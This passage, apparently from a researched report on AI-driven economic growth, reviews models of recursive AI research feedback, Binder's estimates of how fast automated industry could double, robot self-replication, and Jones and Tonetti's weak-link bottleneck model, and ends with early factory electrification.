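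If machines also do the research, growth accelerates when λ / (1 − a) > β, where a is the exponent on capital in production. With λ/β at one third, a must be greater than two thirds. It is about 0.4 today, but full automation with a 5% share for natural resources would raise it to 0.95. So the low economy-wide returns to research, which rule out explosive growth when only research is automated, would not prevent it if production were automated too. Trammell and Korinek expect natural resources to become a tighter constraint eventually, but only after a substantial period of acceleration.

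Several feedback loops together may also sustain accelerating growth when none could alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) derives the general condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as making a table of how much 1% more of each accumulating stock, such as software or chips, speeds up the accumulation of every other. Growth accelerates by itself if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than one.

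For example, suppose 1% more software speeds up software progress by 0.6% and hardware progress by 0.5%, while 1% more hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. Neither can sustain an acceleration by itself, because a 1% increase in either speeds up its own progress by less than 1%. If both rise by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough to sustain an acceleration.

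### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI research is already accelerating in a self-sustaining way, meaning that the acceleration would continue without more human researchers or more computing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. By their estimate, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points. They also assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. The acceleration therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point rise in the score at least doubles research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

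Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff more recently estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, while reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, and they consider even the fourfold estimate very likely too high. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the latest value.

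The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only one stage of training. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold, the threshold is 42%. The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on their choice of a threefold gain.

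Tadepalli, writing a month later, also finds that the speed of efficiency gains matters most. In his model, AI must improve in two ways at once. It must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or the remaining ones will limit progress. It must also do each task with less computing, or a fixed supply of chips will leave too little for each one. For each kind of improvement he estimates a return to research, which must be above one for progress to keep accelerating. His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and the 95% interval for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52.

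Progress accelerates without limit in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That share rises from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The 49% is compatible with the 9% estimate because his condition concerns where the process eventually leads, while Cunningham and colleagues look at how strong the feedback has been so far. His figure may be too high, since he doesn't account for a possible shortage of computing power for experiments or training, which would slow research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments alone used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

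An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Even making that process a hundred times as efficient would cut the total computing needed by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues expect brief accelerations like this because AI will probably help more with some parts of research than with others.

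Faster AI research would not necessarily make the economy grow faster, either. Most of the skills that improve algorithms, such as programming and mathematics, produce results that a computer can check quickly. Cunningham and colleagues show that these skills could start improving faster while the broader abilities that most jobs require improve at their old pace, perhaps for lack of suitable training data. The number of copies would then soar, but each copy could do only some of the economy's jobs.

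## How fast factories, power plants and robots can reproduce themselves

A firm can copy an AI system in minutes, but the factory that the copies will run takes months or years to build. Even if AI could do every job, the output of goods could grow only as fast as factories, mines and power plants could make more of themselves. The upper limit is the *maximum reproduction rate*, the rate at which an economy's physical capital would grow if people reinvested all its output. It is also called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to calculate it.

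### An economy of steel and machines

Imagine an automated economy that makes only steel and machines. A machine in the steelworks makes 4 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in the machine shop makes 2 new machines a year, using 4 tonnes of steel for each. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

With 150 machines, the best split is 100 in the steelworks and 50 in the shop. The steelworks make 400 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the 100 machines the shop can build. Fifteen machines wear out, so the stock grows by 85, or 57% a year. If growth compounds continuously at that rate, the stock doubles every 1.2 years.

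Splitting the machines badly between the steelworks and the shop slows growth. If 120 machines start in the steelworks and 30 in the shop, the shop can build only 60 machines a year and half the steel goes unused. The stock of machines grows by 30% a year until enough new ones have gone to the shop. If the machines had been running one shift a day, adding a second would double each machine's output and raise growth with the best split to 123% a year.

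For a real economy, the calculation requires an *input-output table*, which records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. If x is the list of all industries' outputs, steady growth at rate g requires

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x.

A·x is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a machine. D·x replaces worn-out capital. B lists the equipment and buildings that each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so g·B·x is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. In the example, making one tonne of steel a year takes a quarter of a machine, making one machine a year takes half a machine, and D is a tenth of B. No output goes to households. All the industries can expand together at only one value of g, which is the maximum reproduction rate.

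### The result for American industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), applied this method to American data in a series called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He combines the government's 2017 input-output tables, which cover 398 sectors, with data on how much capital each sector holds and how fast it wears out. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value each year, and structures 2% to 4%. The capital stock comes to about $34 trillion, including roads, water systems and public power utilities.

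Many plants run for only part of the day, so Binder also uses a census survey of how much more they could produce. At *emergency utilisation*, every plant runs day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance and tool changes. At the theoretical limit, no plant ever stops. He expects automated plants to fall between the two.

He replaces the workers by adding one sector that makes robots and another that runs data centres. Every industry buys computing in proportion to its wage bill, and robots for its physical work. The central cost assumptions are the same as those used for the payback times in the second section. A robot body costs $30,000, and replacing each human brain takes one petaFLOP/s of computing.

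The table gives the doubling times from his model in years. Each row includes the adjustments in the rows above it.

| Included in the calculation | Emergency utilisation | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Twice as much capital in mining and energy extraction | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Construction delays | 1.2 | 0.73 (9 months) |
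| An illustrative share for consumption | 2.2 | 1.2 |

If plants kept today's hours, the last two rows would be 1.5 and 3 years. Binder also assumes that capital wears out with age. If it wore out with use instead, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency utilisation and 9 points lower at the round-the-clock limit.

The speed doesn't depend on features unique to American industry. Using coarser data for 16 rich countries, and leaving out two with unreliable figures, Binder gets an average doubling time of 1.3 years with free labour and today's hours. The times range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany.

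These rates are far above ordinary growth mainly because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces what has worn out. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%. Robots would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

In Binder's tables, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time at emergency utilisation from 0.88 to 1.5 years. These figures don't support his claim in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an August 2026 article about the same work, that even a rise this large would not affect growth significantly. Under the second section's range for the human brain, computing needs could be a hundred times the central estimate, which would slow growth further.

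### Waiting for a factory to open

Suppose a unit of capital produces new capital at a rate of a per year, but the new capital takes d years to start work. What starts work today was made d years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of exp(−g·d). The growth rate is therefore the solution of

g = a·exp(−g·d).

Because g is on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value and keep substituting the result back in. With a = 1 and a half-year delay, a guess of 1 gives 0.61, then 0.74, then 0.69, and the answer settles at 0.70. The economy doubles in 0.99 years, rather than 0.69 with no delay.

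| Delay | Doubling time if a = 1 a year | Doubling time if a = 2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 years | 0.35 years |
| Half a year | 0.99 years | 0.61 years |
| Two years | 1.63 years | 1.15 years |

Making capital twice as productive halves the doubling time if there is no delay, but cuts it by less than a third if there is a two-year delay. Delays therefore matter more as the rest of the economy gets faster.

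In his main result, Binder uses average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to about a year of building. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. If the average delay for structures were two years, the doubling time at emergency utilisation would be about 1.4 years, even before counting depletion.

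Waiting for a permit need not leave steel or concrete idle, because a builder can buy them after the permit arrives. In a steadily growing economy, builders can also apply well in advance. But for the first wave of factories, every month spent waiting for a permit adds a month to the schedule. A limit on how many permits officials can issue would be worse, because the number of projects could not keep doubling.

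### Ore, oil and electricity

Rapid growth would use up the best deposits first, and poorer ones need more machinery per tonne. Copper is the most worrying of the common metals. The ore mined today averages about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy twice today's size would draw on ore of about 0.37% and need 1.4 times as much mining capital per tonne. At ten times today's size, those figures would be about 0.15% and 3.3 times. Below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy.

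Even so, Binder calculates that higher metal prices would lower the growth rate by only about two percentage points, because mining is a small part of the economy. Manufacturers could also replace copper with aluminium in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be bulkier. Binder's figures suggest that metal prices would not slow growth much during the first few doublings, but at 1.2 years per doubling, an economy grows tenfold in four years.

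Oil would run short sooner. People have already used about half of all recoverable oil, and roughly 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder estimates that expanding the economy fivefold with today's methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

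Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth. At projected 2030 costs and emergency utilisation, the economy would double in about 1.5 years if all its energy came from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, and in 1.4 years if it came from nuclear power, compared with 0.88 years with fossil fuels. These estimates exclude construction delays and consumption.

The headline doubling time of 1.2 years is too short for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. That estimate allows for a doubling of capital in mining and energy extraction, which slows growth much less than full electrification does. Binder later put the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one, at today's costs. Even that may be optimistic for solar power, because a reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be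 expensive.

### How much people would reinvest

The consumption row in the table comes from a standard model of saving, in which people trade consumption now against more consumption later. Growth is then

g = (r − ρ) / η,

where r is the maximum reproduction rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Setting ρ at 10% a year and η at 1.5 reproduces Binder's figures to within rounding. At emergency utilisation, r is 0.59 and growth is about 0.32, so people reinvest a little over half of what they could.

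Growth is roughly proportional to the share of output reinvested. To reach the explosive-growth threshold of 30% a year, people would have to reinvest about 44% of output at emergency utilisation, or 28% with round-the-clock operation, after replacing worn-out capital. The comparison is rough because the threshold refers to the value of economic output, while Binder measures physical quantities and doesn't convert them into gross domestic product. If machines made everything, the prices used in such a conversion would change drastically.

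*The AI Industrial Explosion* claims that no combination of resource constraints and construction delays could bring growth down to what most economists expect. But a low saving rate could bring it close. If plants ran the same hours as today, robots and computing cost ten times the central estimate, and only a fifth of output were reinvested, growth would be about 7% a year, even before counting depletion and delays.

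People might save more than this if investment paid so well, and Binder thinks competition would push them to. If two equal countries could each grow at a continuous rate of 80% a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the second's output after two years. That would give a country that feared its neighbour a strong reason to reinvest more.

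A reader of the series asked who would buy all the goods. Binder points out that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That demand could absorb about the first three doublings. After that, growth would depend on people wanting things well beyond what we now consider wealth, or on governments and firms building to gain power.

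### Starting from today's economy

All these rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy is more like the steel example with too few machines in the machine shop, because it has plenty of houses, shops and offices but makes few machine tools and hardly any capable robots.

Binder modelled the change with a simpler table of 71 sectors. In his model, a planner decides what to build each year, and consumption never falls below today's level. He measures the economy's size by energy production, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to multiply. Machinery and metals can double within months because they start so small, but electricity is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital.

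Under his most plausible assumptions, energy production takes four to five years to double for the first time. If people save half of output and new capital takes half a year to start producing, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. With 30% saved and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70% doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

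Scrapping old buildings and machines for their parts would save a few months at most, because most of them either make things people still need or, like houses, are of little use for building factories. Running plants for longer hours helps much more. Assuming no construction delays and almost no limit on saving, emergency utilisation cuts the first doubling from 4.3 years to 2.4.

These times start on the day that AI can do all the work. Binder says the calculation depends mostly on automating manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities, so automating the work of doctors and lawyers hardly affects it. The calculation also assumes that investors respond at once and that builders already know how to build automated factories, so early projects would probably be slower in practice. But part of the shift towards robots and machinery might happen before full automation, which would give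 the economy a head start.

### Production methods for cheap labour

The estimates so far assume that every industry uses its 2017 methods, with robots in place of people. Those methods suit an economy in which workers are expensive and interest rates are low. In the third part of his series, Binder looks for methods that would suit cheap labour and fast growth and need no new technology.

The safest saving to assume comes from removing things that exist only for human workers, such as office buildings, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. Together with faster construction, this raises the growth rate at emergency utilisation to 0.88 a year, a doubling time of about nine months. Bringing ordinary plants closer to the standard of the best ones raises the rate slightly further.

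Cheap, short-lived equipment could also shorten doubling times. If the economy doubled every year, a machine that lasted 30 years would wear out in an economy a billion times larger, so its last decades of service would be worth almost nothing. A flimsier machine that was quicker to build would be a better investment. It is hard to know how much flimsier equipment could be, and Binder's limits for each type are estimates by the AI model Claude that aren't based on measurements.

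Older production methods could also allow faster reproduction. American factories have spent decades replacing workers with machines, which raises output per worker but often requires more capital per tonne of product. Binder calculates that the maximum reproduction rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. His model therefore selects from the production methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, but only for the 97 sectors whose products he considers comparable.

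With all these changes, his central estimate is a growth rate of one to two per year, which means a doubling every four to eight months. He assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory waiting time and that builders match the fastest construction on record. He hasn't recalculated the effect of depletion. The estimate also leaves out consumption, which would lengthen the doubling time to 7–14 months with the same values of ρ and η as before.

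### Robots that make robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also estimate a doubling time of about a year. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. Davidson wrote the 2021 Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth.

They expect growth in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, perhaps by watching them through cameras and advising each one. Next, robots replace the workers, and factories make more robots. Finally, very small machines build other machines, because small things can reproduce faster than large ones.

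They think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Better-performing workers would double it, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. They ignore diminishing returns in the last step. With the production function from the first section, twice as many workers using the same machines would raise output by only about half.

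For the second stage, the appendix to *The Industrial Explosion* gives two estimates of how fast robots could double. The first is based on American manufacturers, whose capital is worth about twice their yearly output. At that rate, factories would need about two years to produce new equipment worth as much as their existing capital. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, reducing the doubling time to about a year or less.

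The second method, which Davidson and Hadshar trust less, starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner expects to use the factory for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, most factories would be new, and the robots' work would have to cover their cost much sooner. Accounting for this and the extra cost of building quickly raises the estimate to one to two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management then lowers it to about one year.

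Their agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because he suggested their first method and both analyses use American government data on capital and output. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, though people still did most of the work of making them.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect robots to get cheaper with experience. They guess that the robot population would double between one and five times before the cost halved and the growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the population doubles once a year at first. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. As with Ord's generation time, the doubling time can't keep shrinking forever. Davidson and Hadshar put the eventual minimum at days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers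 in days and rats in about six weeks.

*The Industrial Explosion* also guesses that resources won't stop growth, partly because shortages have never capped it before. One reader fairly objected that for most of history people lived at the limit of what the land could feed. Past shortages also developed over decades, which gave people time to find substitutes. They would have much less time in an economy that doubled every year.

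### Whether chip factories could keep up

The most serious objection in the online discussion of Binder's series came from a reader who argued that doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be very hard with current technology, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. A chip shortage might not appear in the first doubling, but it could by the fourth.

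Replying under the username djbinder, Binder said that chips would be a small part of total capital even at pessimistic costs, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by starting more factories. He acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and that his use of broad sectors might hide a bottleneck. He assumes computing needs comparable to the human brain's. If they were a thousand times greater, he would expect them to slow growth sharply, but only until computing became cheaper.

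Chips' small share of capital doesn't settle the matter, because in an input-output model the economy can't run without chips, however little it spends on them. Their low cost keeps the growth rate high only if chip makers can expand at roughly that cost, which the reader doubts. The world's AI computing capacity is doubling about every nine months, but part of that growth comes from better chips, and Binder's calculation assumes no improvement in technology. Another reader suggested that older types of chip would be much easier to multiply, but it's unclear whether AI workers could run on them cheaply enough.

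Binder has mentioned a fourth part, about the limits of advanced technology, but the last post on his list was the third part, from 20 June 2026. He discussed related questions, including the physical limits to growth, in Forethought's July podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. No independent recalculation of his results seems to have appeared by early October. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises the growth models of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu, which work differently from Binder's.

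Vasco Grilo, who shared the podcast in a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. The calculation does assume full automation. Binder acknowledges that this may never happen, and argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly betting that it won't.

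## How much the tasks that stay with people slow growth

In calculating growth rates, Binder assumes that machines can do every job an industrial economy needs. If people still have to do some of those jobs, growth depends on how much the rest of production relies on that work. Economists call an essential task a *weak link* if its scarcity limits total output. The usual illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

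Charles Jones, whose research equation appeared in the third section, applies the idea to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post about the essay, asks whether anyone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become would have predicted another half-century of 2% growth.

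Jones thinks AI could well speed up growth, but that the large gains will come only once machines do the vast majority of the tasks that are weak links. He also warns that harm could come sooner than the benefits, because damaging a single link, such as the financial system's software, can be enough to cause it.

### The ceiling on output

Jones and Tonetti (2026) turn this into a growth model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Output requires many tasks, and firms use people or machines for each, whichever is cheaper. As in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, a machine can fully replace a person within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one.

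The ceiling is easiest to derive when the elasticity is one half. Let s be the share of today's costs that goes to the tasks AI will take over. M is the quantity of those tasks and H the quantity of all the others, both as multiples of today's. Output, also as a multiple of today's, is then given by

1/Y = s/M + (1 − s)/H.

Today M, H and Y all equal one. If AI makes its tasks infinitely abundant, s/M falls to zero. If the quantity of the other tasks stays the same, what remains is

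Y = 1 / (1 − s).

Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so an infinite supply of it would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. If AI took over tasks that make up half of all costs, output could double, as in the first section's insurance example. If those tasks made up 90% of costs, output could rise tenfold.

For any other elasticity σ below one, the ceiling is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

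| Cost share of the unlimited tasks | Ceiling if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 in the latest version of their paper. They take cognitive work to be about a third of output and conclude that infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by only 18% (19% without their rounding). At an elasticity of one or more, output has no ceiling, so Hanson could reserve some jobs for people and still get growth of 31% a year indefinitely.

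Even if output has a ceiling, it can grow explosively for a while. An economy that could grow at most tenfold could still grow by 30% a year for almost nine years.

Retraining raises the ceiling, as it did for the insurer. Suppose people used to do everything, and AI takes over tasks that made up 90% of the cost. If all the displaced workers switch to the remaining tasks, H rises tenfold, and at an elasticity of one half the ceiling rises from 10 to 100. But retraining takes years, and some translators would not make good electricians, so 10 is the safer estimate for the early years.

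### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti first use the model to explain past growth of *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth that isn't due to having more machines or workers. In American private business, it averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023.

In the model, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens, because a firm switches to a machine just when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Productivity growth is therefore

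baseline + capital share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement).

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity across all tasks. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti need to know how quickly machines have taken over tasks, because each takeover raises output per worker by letting people concentrate on fewer tasks. By their measure, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At an elasticity of 0.3, that would raise labour's effectiveness by 1.7 / 0.7, or 2.4% a year. Labour's effectiveness actually grew 2.3% a year, so the baseline is about −0.1%. Machines must then have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce the observed growth.

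They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. Productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from over a third to almost nothing, and further improvement in those tasks would hardly have mattered. In agriculture, productivity growth would have been only 28% lower. For the other industries, they stop automation in 1987, which lowers productivity growth by 57% in motor vehicles, 50% in both retail and software, and 20% in computers.

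No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that already existed in 1950. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates. For private business, the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

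ChatGPT's estimates are a weak basis for such a precise result. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, machines improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and almost all productivity growth must have come from elsewhere. The work also shows signs of haste, as the published instructions for motor vehicles tell ChatGPT to consider the fraction of *farms* that have automated each task. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, which would reveal random error but not a consistent bias in them.

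### Two projections

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that research and production use the same mix of people and machines. More automation then produces more ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. They run the model from 2020 with two sets of numbers.

If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. (The two figures don't quite fit together. A 13% lead after 40 years requires average growth of about 2.3%, so a steadily rising rate should pass 2.5% nearer 2060.)

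In the other projection, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. The starting rate is twice the American economy's normal rate, so the projection is a better guide to how long the acceleration might take, about 40 years, than to when it would happen.

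What separates the projections is the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

Φ = (people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / output growth.

Growth explodes if Φ is above one. The calculation uses 0.5% a year for people's improvement, a figure chosen by introspection, and 3% for total output growth. An automation rate of 1.7%, which came from ChatGPT, gives a Φ of just under one, and the computer industry's 4% gives about two. A rate of 1.75% would reach the threshold, so a slightly higher number from ChatGPT would change the long-run outcome. Even below the threshold, growth in the full model eventually settles at 19% a year, though only after a very long transition. The slow projection is therefore a claim about the next several decades.

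Weak links still slow growth when the feedback is strong. A simple equation with the computer industry's values of Φ and initial growth reaches infinity in 23 years, compared with about 40 in the full model.

The figures have also changed a good deal within a few months.

| | Version 0.3, January 2026 | Version 0.4, March 2026 | Jones's slides, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.5 | 0.3 | not stated |
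| Machines' yearly lead in improvement, private business | 6.2 points | 3.6 points | not stated |
| Productivity growth lost by stopping automation in 1950 | 134% | 87% | not stated |
| Extra income in 2060 if history continues | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040 if everything improves like computers | none given | 9.6% | 13% |

Most of the difference between the first two versions comes from the elasticity. In January, Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5, citing common practice and a typical median from surveys of the research. In March, they cited one of the same surveys for a mean of 0.3. They also argued that estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are upper limits for the one they use, because in practice firms can also change which tasks they automate. A lower elasticity means each automated task did less to raise output per worker, so the same history implies slower improvement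 in machines. The January figure of 134% implies that productivity would have fallen without further automation.

*Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports a 75-year delay before explosive growth. They later added the computer-industry projection, and Jones's May slides raise that projection again without giving a reason. A reference to "the Jones and Tonetti result" is therefore unclear unless it gives the version and the scenario.

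### Replies to the weak-link argument

The blogger Bayesian Investor, who puts the elasticity behind the newer figures at 0.2, argued in July 2026 that the speed of automation matters far more than this elasticity. The elasticity limits growth only while the scarce tasks need people, and he expects general-purpose robots to match a typical person around the end of this decade. He forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and thinks energy is more likely than labour to limit it. His evidence is that AI systems have quickly become able to do longer tasks and now learn skills that carry over between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this.

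They answer partly with the computer-industry projection, which already assumes automation much faster than in the past and still takes decades. They also list tasks they expect people to keep doing for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building. Jones adds that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for them.

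But the model can't settle this dispute, because its speed of automation comes from past data. Both sides accept the data but disagree about whether the trend will continue. If the share of tasks that people do falls by 1.7% a year, it halves in 41 years, and at 4% a year it halves in 17. If Bayesian Investor is right about robots, halving could take two or three years once they were cheap and plentiful, and Jones and Tonetti's equations would then give very fast growth. The slow development of self-driving cars is a fair reason to doubt that physical work will be automated so quickly, though for most of that time developers didn't have the general-purpose AI that Bayesian Investor is counting on.

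Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions whether relationships estimated over the past 40 years or more will still hold with AI. He notes that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. But a bottleneck would make its owner rich, so firms would direct research at it. AI might also make research itself more productive, or improve AI faster than it improves other technology. Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that firms can accumulate.

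Jones and Tonetti have a good answer to their critics on the elasticity, which describes how tasks combine, not how well machines do them. Almost all estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below one, and computers' share of income has fallen as computers have become more abundant, which is what the model predicts. Both sides agree that the elasticity stops limiting growth if machines can do every task. Jones had already written in 2019, with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, that bottlenecks could constrain AI's effect on growth, and that fully automating both production and research could still make growth explosive.

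Their answer on the direction of research is weaker. They acknowledge that research effort would presumably have shifted if automation had stopped in 1950, but their projections leave such shifts out. Coey's digital workers would make less difference than they seem to, because the model already counts them as capital. They would speed up growth only if they were better than other machines at the tasks people still do. Coey concedes that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

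Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, whose condition for combined feedback loops appears in the third section, find that growth still accelerates despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's results are compatible with this, since growth accelerates in both of their projections. But they argue that the last weak links can delay explosive growth long after the feedback has become strong enough to produce it.

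### Estimating the human-only share

The ceiling formula requires an estimate of 1 − s, the share of costs that will stay with people. There is no standard procedure for estimating this share, but Jones and Tonetti's task lists suggest one.

1. Choose one product or service and list every task needed to deliver it, including those that take very little time today. Describe each task by its purpose ("till the soil"), so that a new tool doesn't count as a new task.
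2. For each task, decide whether a machine could do it by the forecast date for less than a person costs, and whether the law and the customers would allow it. Use fractions for tasks that a machine could do in part.
3. Add up the share of today's costs that goes to the tasks left over.
4. Calculate the ceiling for elasticities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75, with and without displaced workers moving into the remaining tasks.
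5. Ask someone else to repeat the first three steps without seeing the answers. If one person gets 5% and the other 20%, the ceiling at an elasticity of one half could be anywhere from 5 to 20.

The most likely mistake is to underestimate the share of tasks that stay with people, because small tasks are easy to forget. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more, because the job involves much more than reading scans.

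National growth figures would reveal such a mistake far too late. In the projection that continues historical trends, income per person is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of tasks forever. Firms that already use AI heavily are a better place to look for signs of the mistake.

Suppose a forecaster expects an insurer's AI to take over everything except disputes, which make up 10% of costs. A few years later, the insurer can do ten times as much of the automated work, but its disputes staff hasn't grown. If the elasticity of substitution between automated and human work is one half, the forecast is 1 / (0.9/10 + 0.1), or 5.3 times as many settled claims. If the insurer settles only 1.8 times as many, solving the same equation for the human-only share gives about 50%. Perhaps the AI can assess photographs of a damaged roof, but someone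 still has to climb up to inspect it.

The shortfall could have other causes. At an elasticity of 0.3, the same result implies a human-only share of 25%, still well above the original estimate. The insurer may also have bought the software without using it much, in which case the automated work hasn't grown tenfold. The insurer's spending helps distinguish these explanations. If inspections are holding up claims, claims will queue for an inspector, inspectors' pay will rise, and at an elasticity of one half, human tasks will account for about 91% of the insurer's costs, compared with the 53% the original estimate implied. If the software is barely used, there will be no queue and no reason for inspectors' pay to rise.

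## Electric power in factories, 1880s to 1920s

American manufacturers bought electric motors for about three decades before their factories became much more productive. David (1990), an economic historian, made this a standard example of slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which drew a parallel with the computers of his own time. (A dynamo is a machine that generates electricity.)

Thomas Edison built the first central power stations in the early 1880s and began selling electric power in 1882. The first factory motor probably began running in 1883 (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). By 1889, factory motors had a combined capacity of just over 15,000 horsepower, about 0.3% of total capacity for driving machinery. Devine's figures for later years show that this share grew slowly.

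| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | just under 25% |
| 1919 | over 53% |
| 1929 | about 78% |

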